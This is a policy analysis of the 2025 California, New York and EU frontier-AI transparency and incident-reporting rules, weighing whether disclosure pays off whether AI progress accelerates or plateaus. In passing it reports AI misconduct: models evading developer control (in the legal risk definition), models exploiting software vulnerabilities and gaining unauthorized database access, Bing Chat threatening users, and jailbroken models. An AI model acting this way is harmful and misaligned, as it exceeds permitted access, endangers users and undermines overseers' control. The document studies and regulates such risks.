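# Frontier AI transparency and incident-reporting laws of 2025: are they worth having whether AI progress speeds up or stalls?

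## The three sets of rules and the dispute over AI's pace

In 2025, California, New York and the European Union each adopted rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The rules differ considerably in legal force and detail, but all three sets require companies to explain how they manage severe risks from their models and to report serious incidents to a public authority.

Supporters often defend such rules by pointing to how fast AI changes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, so mandated transparency is the right place to start. This argument depends on AI continuing to change quickly. Some supporters go further and hold that disclosure and incident reporting cost so little, and produce such widely useful information, that they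 are worth having even if progress stalls.

### Frontier models and training compute

All three sets of rules concern foundation models, which European texts call general-purpose AI models. California's statute defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and is adaptable to many distinct tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models.

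*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models at a given time. Because that definition covers different models as AI advances, it is awkward to write into law. California and New York therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training means running examples through the model and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve the output. This takes more arithmetic for larger models and larger datasets, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, which is much harder to do for capabilities. Both states set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), while the EU presumes "systemic risk" above a tenth of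 that.

The state laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lost jobs and misleading political ads, however much harm they do.

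### Why people disagree about the pace

AI models improved quickly through 2026. People disagree about what comes next, and the disagreement is partly about how AI research works.

Some people expect AI progress to speed up because AI systems already write code and help run experiments, so better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Others expect a slowdown because each generation of models has tended to need far more compute than the last, and the money, chips and electricity for the next one may not arrive. Good training data may run short too. Which is right depends largely on what limits AI research. If the main limit is researchers' time and ideas, AI can supply more of both, and each model can speed up work on the next. Extra automated researchers would add much less if the main limit is compute for experiments, because they would all need the same limited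 supply of chips.

Bommasani and colleagues, the experts California consulted, left the dispute over AI's pace open. They report that experts disagree about artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that matches or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The disagreements cover how to define it, whether anyone can build it, when, and how long it would take to spread.

The rules need testing against only two paths for AI progress, acceleration and plateau. Under acceleration, AI capabilities improve faster than before, partly because AI does AI research. Under a plateau, the capabilities of the best models stop improving much for several years. Steady progress between the two may be the most likely outcome, but a policy that makes sense on both paths will probably make sense there too.

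A measure is trajectory-neutral if its benefits exceed its costs on both paths, even if it is more useful on one than the other. Policy writers more often use the broader terms "robust" and "no-regret". "Trajectory-neutral" refers only to the pace of AI, whereas a robust policy might also have to survive a change of government or a court challenge.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of large models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI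 safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the developers' work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, even outside high-risk settings. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted enforceable guardrails. But he wanted them based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, meaning that the state should study where the technology was heading before it fixed the rules.

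He gave that job to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out on 17 June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles but endorse no particular bill. None of the principles depends on predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive or which path AI development will take. They argue that outsiders know too little about how developers acquire data, secure their models and test them before release, so the state should require developers to publish more, protect whistleblowers, give outside evaluators legal protection and collect reports of harm once models are in use. They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules designed mainly to give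 future rule-makers better information. They do address pace in the last principle, on thresholds, where they argue that technology and society change so fast that legislators should expect to revise any number they write into law, and perhaps the metric too.

Senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt a pending bill, SB 53, around the report. The bill had so far dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In July 2025, his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the bill would also require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents. Weeks earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, which left California free to proceed.

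Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols. The legislature said in its findings in SB 53 that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough. The law adds less work for a company that already publishes a safety document, but only information that companies would otherwise have withheld counts toward the law's benefit.

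Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the industry's first response as cautiously supportive. Anthropic endorsed the final bill. OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, but they stressed the case for a federal law that would override a patchwork of state laws.

The statute drops SB 1047's new board and compulsory off-switch. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish and comply with a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company, so the state can largely enforce only what the company has promised. With each new frontier model, the company must publish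 a model report that summarizes the risk assessments and their results. It must also send regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, including before release, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also receives reports of critical safety incidents.

### New York's rewritten law

New York began with a tougher bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the state legislature in June 2025, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

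Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In a signing memorandum quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

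The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the versions. The amendments removed the audit requirement, the ban on risky deployment, and the section that protected employees who report safety concerns. The definitions of frontier model and catastrophic risk now match those in SB 53 almost word for word.

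New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a fee toward the office's running costs. The office has broad power to write rules, including power to consider further reporting requirements, which Cooley notes has no equivalent in SB 53. If AI changes quickly, the office may be able to adjust its rules without new legislation.

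The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office opened registration before then, and in November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Congress could still override all of these state laws, and in March 2026 the White House was urging it to do so.

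### The EU's act and its code

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has required every provider of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones, must also assess and mitigate that risk. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements, and signing it is voluntary.

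According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the act. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the act and must show in some other way that it complies. It has to persuade the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

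Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few with systemic-risk models and is the one comparable to the American laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the chapter's main commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a model report before release and reports serious incidents. It must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and may proceed only if they are. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has such a condition. The European rules therefore require more than disclosure, so an argument that disclosure imposes little burden covers only part of them.

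Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, the best known of which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers severe risk, and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

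Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta had still not signed a year later, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

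During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed their practices with them, but it could not compel or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The office still prefers to try such talks first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

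Only the Californian and European rules have taken effect so far, so New York's law has no record to judge. By early December 2026, SB 53 had applied for eleven months and the EU's duties for sixteen, with EU enforcement powers in place for the last four.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Regulator | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cal OES receives reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish model reports; send summaries of internal-use risks; report critical safety incidents |
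| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act: duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026. Code: voluntary | AI Office | Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents. Code: safety framework and model report to the AI Office; proceed only if risks are acceptable |

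## When a disclosure rule pays off at any pace of progress

A disclosure rule can help in two ways. Someone may make a different decision after reading what a company has published or filed. For example, a regulator may open an inquiry, or a legislature may tighten the law. Economists call this benefit the value of information. The rule may also affect the company's behavior directly. A company that has to describe its safeguards in public may take more care over them, and one that has to report an incident within days may deal with it sooner.

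Let V stand for the value of information, D for the direct effects and C for the cost, all in dollars a year. The test for a trajectory-neutral rule is then

V + D > C

on each path separately. A large surplus under acceleration cannot make up for a shortfall on a plateau.

Disclosure rules require companies to pay compliance staff. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that detailed reports could also expose trade secrets or security vulnerabilities. SB 53 lets companies redact such material, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Redaction reduces these risks, but it can also make the reports less useful.

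### Two looser tests

Analysts more often use a probability-weighted average. They multiply a rule's estimated net benefit on each path by the probability of that path and add the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule gains $100 million a year under acceleration and loses $20 million a year on a plateau. The loss means it fails the strict test. But if the two paths are equally likely, its average net benefit is $40 million a year, and the average stays positive as long as the probability of acceleration is above one in six.

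Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded on the same path. Adopting the rule could lead to a regret of $20 million if progress stalls, while rejecting it could lead to a regret of $100 million if progress accelerates. This approach therefore favours adopting the rule, and it does not require estimating how likely each path is.

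When the only alternative is no rule, any rule that passes the strict test also passes the other two. It may still not be the best rule available, since another could do better on both paths.

The strict test is useful mainly because people cannot agree on the odds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a record of past cases, as a car insurer does, nor a precise model, as a poker player does, and their personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, "or at least not harmful", if their key assumptions turn out to be wrong. This standard is slightly weaker than the strict test, because it would allow a rule that does no net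 good or harm if progress stalls.

The strict test only partly avoids the problem they describe. It doesn't require a probability of acceleration, but anyone putting a figure on V still has to estimate how likely dangerous models are on each path, which is no easier.

### What a report is worth

The value of information is the expected result of choosing after seeing a report minus the expected result of choosing without it, where "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a decision-maker would do the same thing whatever the report contained, the report has no value for that decision.

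In a hypothetical example, a set of disclosure rules costs $40 million a year. Each year there is a 10% chance of a dangerous state, in which AI models will cause a $1 billion loss unless the government takes a precaution. The precaution costs $200 million and always prevents the loss.

Without any reports, the government can either pay $200 million or do nothing and face a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. Doing nothing costs less on average, because the expected loss is $100 million.

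With perfect reports, the government would pay for the precaution only in the one year in ten when it is needed, at an average cost of $20 million a year. Perfect reports are therefore worth $80 million a year, twice what the rules cost.

Real reports miss some dangerous cases. Suppose they catch half and never raise a false alarm. Each year the government then has a 5% chance of paying for the precaution, an expected cost of $10 million, and a 5% chance of suffering the loss, an expected cost of $50 million. The total is $60 million, compared with $100 million without reports, so the reports are worth $40 million. The rules cost the same amount, so they break even and fail the strict test unless they also have some direct effect. Reports that catch only a tenth of the dangerous cases are worth $8 million, a fifth of what the rules cost.

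When lawmakers decide which incidents companies must report, they have to weigh the work of reporting against the value of the information. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the final version of SB 53 set a much higher threshold for reporting than earlier drafts. That reduces the work for companies but may leave governments with less information for preventing future harm.

A modest direct effect on companies' behavior can change the result. Suppose the duty to publish makes companies careful enough to cut the chance of danger from 10% to 9%. If reports catch half of the dangerous cases, the expected cost falls to $54 million, and the rules' total benefit of $46 million is enough for them to pay for themselves. If reports catch only a tenth, the extra care would have to cut the chance of danger to about 6.5% for the rules to pay for themselves.

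False alarms reduce the value of reports. If reports flag half of the dangerous cases but also a tenth of the safe ones, the government spends an average of $18 million a year on unneeded precautions, which lowers the value of the reports from $40 million to $22 million.

Now suppose the possible loss is $20 billion and everything else in the original example stays the same. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $2 billion, so the government should take the $200 million precaution without waiting for a report. Reports that catch half of the dangerous cases are worth nothing to this decision because they cannot change it. If no warning arrives, the chance of danger falls only from 10% to about 5%, which leaves an expected loss of about $1 billion, still far more than the precaution costs.

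| Quality of the reports (no false alarms) | Annual value if the possible loss is $1 billion | Annual value if the possible loss is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Catch every dangerous case | $80 million | $180 million |
| Catch half | $40 million | $0 |
| Catch a tenth | $8 million | $0 |

Information can become less valuable as the stakes rise. If reports catch half of the dangerous cases, their value peaks at $90 million when the possible loss is $2 billion. Acting and doing nothing then have the same expected cost, so a report has the best chance of improving the choice. As the possible loss grows further, the value falls, reaching zero at $3.8 billion. At $20 billion, reports are useful only if they catch more than about 91% of the dangerous cases, because otherwise the risk that remains when there is no warning is too high to justify skipping the precaution.

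People can easily read too much into the absence of bad news. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches had contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

The example is simpler than real policy in two ways. Governments make many decisions about AI, and a report that is useless for one may be useful for another. Governments also don't always take a precaution, even when it would lower their expected costs. Suppose that, with $20 billion at stake, a government would do nothing until it saw a report. If reports revealed half of the dangerous cases, they would cut its expected cost from $2 billion to about $1 billion, so they would be worth almost $1 billion a year. Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 suggest that some governments want this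 kind of evidence before they act.

### The evidence dilemma

The main argument for disclosure starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

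In *Trust but Verify*, a report the Carnegie Endowment published in November, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) apply the dilemma to California and describe SB 53 as a way to ease it by producing evidence for later policy. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues also note that some risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Several contributors, including lead writer Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 report that shaped SB 53, so *Trust but Verify* is partly a case for the law by people who helped design it.

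Casper and colleagues explain why a lack of evidence might justify disclosure rules even if it doesn't justify stricter ones. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, which may turn out to be mistaken, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which helps produce the missing evidence. If lawmakers set a registration threshold in the wrong place, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, but Casper and colleagues consider that burden practically negligible compared with the possible harms from AI.

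This argument covers most of what California and New York require, but not the EU code's condition on acceptable risk, which is substantive.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and his co-author Christoph Winter argue more broadly for "radical optionality" (Bullock 2026), in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the ability to regulate well later. Bullock puts reporting duties, transparency rules and whistleblower protections first because he thinks they improve security without significantly harming innovation.

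Bullock addresses this argument to people who see at least a small chance that AI will transform society within roughly 15 years, and he doesn't try to persuade those who are certain that it won't. The longer essay, *Radical Optionality*, goes further, arguing that if governments take that possibility seriously, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth doing. This may be a good reason to adopt disclosure rules, but it depends on the very high stakes of one path and doesn't show that the rules would be worth having if progress stalls. Very high stakes can also justify taking precautions immediately, which may make reports less useful.

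The evidence dilemma also depends partly on rapid progress. If capabilities stopped improving for several years, researchers would have time to study existing models, and governments would lose less by waiting. Disclosure would then be worthwhile mainly if it revealed problems with models that people already use.

### Agreement between rival forecasters

Some of the most direct support for disclosure at any pace of progress comes from people who disagree about where AI is heading. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In November 2025, the team behind it published a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay grew out of a workshop where several participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

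They still disagreed widely about the longer term. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that also works faster and more cheaply than people. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep outperforming the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both groups nevertheless wanted governments to require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures. They also supported regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and detailed reports from developers explaining why they believe their systems are safe. They agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results should therefore reach the public quickly. They thought this transparency would be useful even if AI never starts to improve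 itself rapidly.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some policies help in one future and do harm in another. Limits on who can build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would concentrate the market. Releasing powerful models openly promotes competition but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Transparency requirements and incident reporting don't involve this conflict, so Narayanan and Kapoor count them among the "no regret" policies that help whatever happens.

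The agreement is good evidence that the case for disclosure doesn't depend on one view of AI's future, but it leaves two gaps. First, neither group predicted a plateau in capabilities. Both thought AI systems would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, though Narayanan and Kapoor mainly expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. Second, the joint essay doesn't weigh the benefits of transparency against its drawbacks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the balance between industry's interests and everyone else's as a mostly separate question, but a policy can help in every future and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

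### Do people use mandated disclosures?

Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan are the best-known critics of disclosure as a policy tool. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They reviewed other researchers' studies of such mandates and concluded that they generally don't work. They argue that even when disclosure seems to succeed, its costs usually outweigh its benefits, and that it can crowd out better regulation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

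In their account, disclosure fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose useful information and describe it clearly. Companies must interpret the requirement, gather the data and present it honestly. Readers must then find the information, understand it and use it. If five such steps each had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole process would work about a third of the time. In the $1 billion example, reports that catch half of the dangerous cases are worth $20 million if officials act on only half of them.

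Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples involve ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as borrowers comparing loans or patients considering surgery. The main readers of frontier AI disclosures, by contrast, are regulators, researchers, journalists and rival companies. Many of them can understand a safety framework, and only one has to notice a problem and tell everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is also limited to standardized information that lawmakers require one party to give another. They do not deny that information can help people decide.

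Their concerns about lawmakers and companies are harder to dismiss. A company may write a vague safety framework, and expert readers need enough time and staff to use what they receive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. Investigators have to work out why each incident happened and look for patterns across incidents, and methods for this in AI safety are still at an early stage.

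Other scholars replied to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in a 2015 series in The Regulatory Review. One argued that they had overreached by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Another pointed to studies in which disclosure policies had succeeded. In their own essay in the series, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider urged policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then consider what kind would help.

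A third contributor to The Regulatory Review accepted that disclosure usually fails but blamed governments for not regulating markets effectively, calling disclosure a "fig leaf" for the missing regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar criticism of California's law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group argues that SB 53 falls far short of what is needed to protect the public because it does not require companies to mitigate the risks they find.

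The criticism matters because a warning has little value if nobody can act on it. SB 53 mostly lets the state enforce companies' own promises, so it may not give officials the power to order a precaution. Bommasani and colleagues partly answer this in the California report, saying that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal without new AI-specific powers. Where they cannot, the legislature would have to act, which could take too long if AI is advancing quickly.

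### When gathering evidence becomes a reason to wait

Casper and colleagues support disclosure, but they warn that calls for more evidence can delay action that is already justified. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used this tactic for decades. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues see a similar argument in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, when Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties.

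A disclosure law could give legislators another reason to wait, because they can say they want to see the reports first. In the $20 billion example, a government that takes the precaution immediately pays $200 million. If it waits for a warning and the reports identify only half of the dangerous cases, its expected cost rises to about $1 billion. The reports would leave it roughly $800 million a year worse off because it treated the absence of a warning as evidence of safety.

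Casper and colleagues think the law should require more disclosure now, since companies will otherwise choose what to reveal. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies can even have a reason not to record dangers internally, because an opponent might use the documents in court. A legal duty to document risks can therefore create evidence that would not otherwise exist. It can also encourage companies to take more care, if courts and the public can compare their practices with those of competitors.

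Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that disclosure is burdensome by saying that major developers have already committed to many of these practices. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do. This overlap also limits the law's benefit, so the law is most useful when a company doesn't do what it claims, or would stop disclosing if its competitors did.

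Legislators can also act before a disaster, or even an incident report, if they accept more kinds of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues advise counting modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that disclosure will lead to too much regulation. Bullock acknowledges the libertarian concern that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and he cannot promise that it won't. But he argues that companies may still benefit, because a well-informed government could respond in a more targeted way to a sudden public demand for regulation. Casper and colleagues add that disclosure doesn't automatically lead to stricter laws. Legislators would still have to find the evidence persuasive. They might misread it, though, and the harm from an unnecessary law would then count against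 the disclosure rules, as a false alarm would.

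## Which developers and models are covered

Whether a company has duties under these rules depends mainly on how much computation it used to train a model and, in California and New York, on its revenue.

### The American filters

In either state, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one it intends to take past that threshold. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times and training reinforces whatever led to the better attempts. The definition doesn't mention release, so a company can be a frontier developer before anyone outside it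 has used the model.

Frontier developers of every size must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

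That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies under the same control. A small laboratory inside a conglomerate can therefore count as large, while an independent start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has almost no revenue does not. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its September 2025 hearing on the amended bill.

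New York's law originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced that threshold with a revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. Companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

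### The European filter

In the EU, the lighter duties for general-purpose models start at roughly 10^23 operations, and the systemic-risk duties at 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain these thresholds. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Since companies allocate compute in advance, the notice may be due before training begins.

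Exceeding the 10^25 compute threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can rebut with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced models. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not qualify a model for exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

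California and New York have no such procedure for individual models, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations falls outside both laws whatever it can do. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework* and concluded that EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

### A worked calculation

For a large language model, the Commission gives a simple estimate of training compute:

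C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The Commission states the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number of active parameters.

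Consider a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 4% below the American threshold. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then add another 10%, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer that planned the extra training from the start would have been a frontier developer all along. The same model passes the European threshold early in its first training run, after about 4.2 trillion tokens.

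A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that peak, 50,000 H100s would take about 56 days to reach 9.6 × 10^25 operations and a little over two more days to reach 10^26.

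The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. With that margin, this model's true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. The whole range is far above the European threshold, but the error could determine whether the American laws apply. California's definition gives no method of estimation and no margin of error.

### Who the rules reach now

Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model exceeds 10^26 operations, which seems to conflict with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude estimate speculative.

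According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. This suggests that the laws cover these companies. New York's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will provide a more official count.

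The EU threshold of 10^25 operations covers a wider group. By about mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above it from a dozen developers, including Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded it. Some of the models on the list may not be available in the EU, so the EU rules may apply to fewer of them.

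Foreign developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, get no special exemption in the states' definitions. Many of them may stay outside the laws because they use less compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below the American line, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. (Jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.)

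Such models can also be very capable. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored near the top on coding and agentic tasks (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*). High scores alone do not bring Moonshot under either state law, but they could matter in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. The EU rules apply to foreign companies that offer a model there, even as a free download, and require them to appoint a representative in the EU. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

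It is less clear whether SB 53 covers companies that adapt someone else's open-weight model. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen extensively. SB 53 seems to count the compute used to train the original model, so Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it had, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. The statute's definition of a frontier developer offers Airbnb some defense, because it refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

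Under the Commission's clearer rule, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, a third would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training it on another 13 trillion tokens. Few companies modify another company's model on that scale.

### How the counts change with the pace of AI

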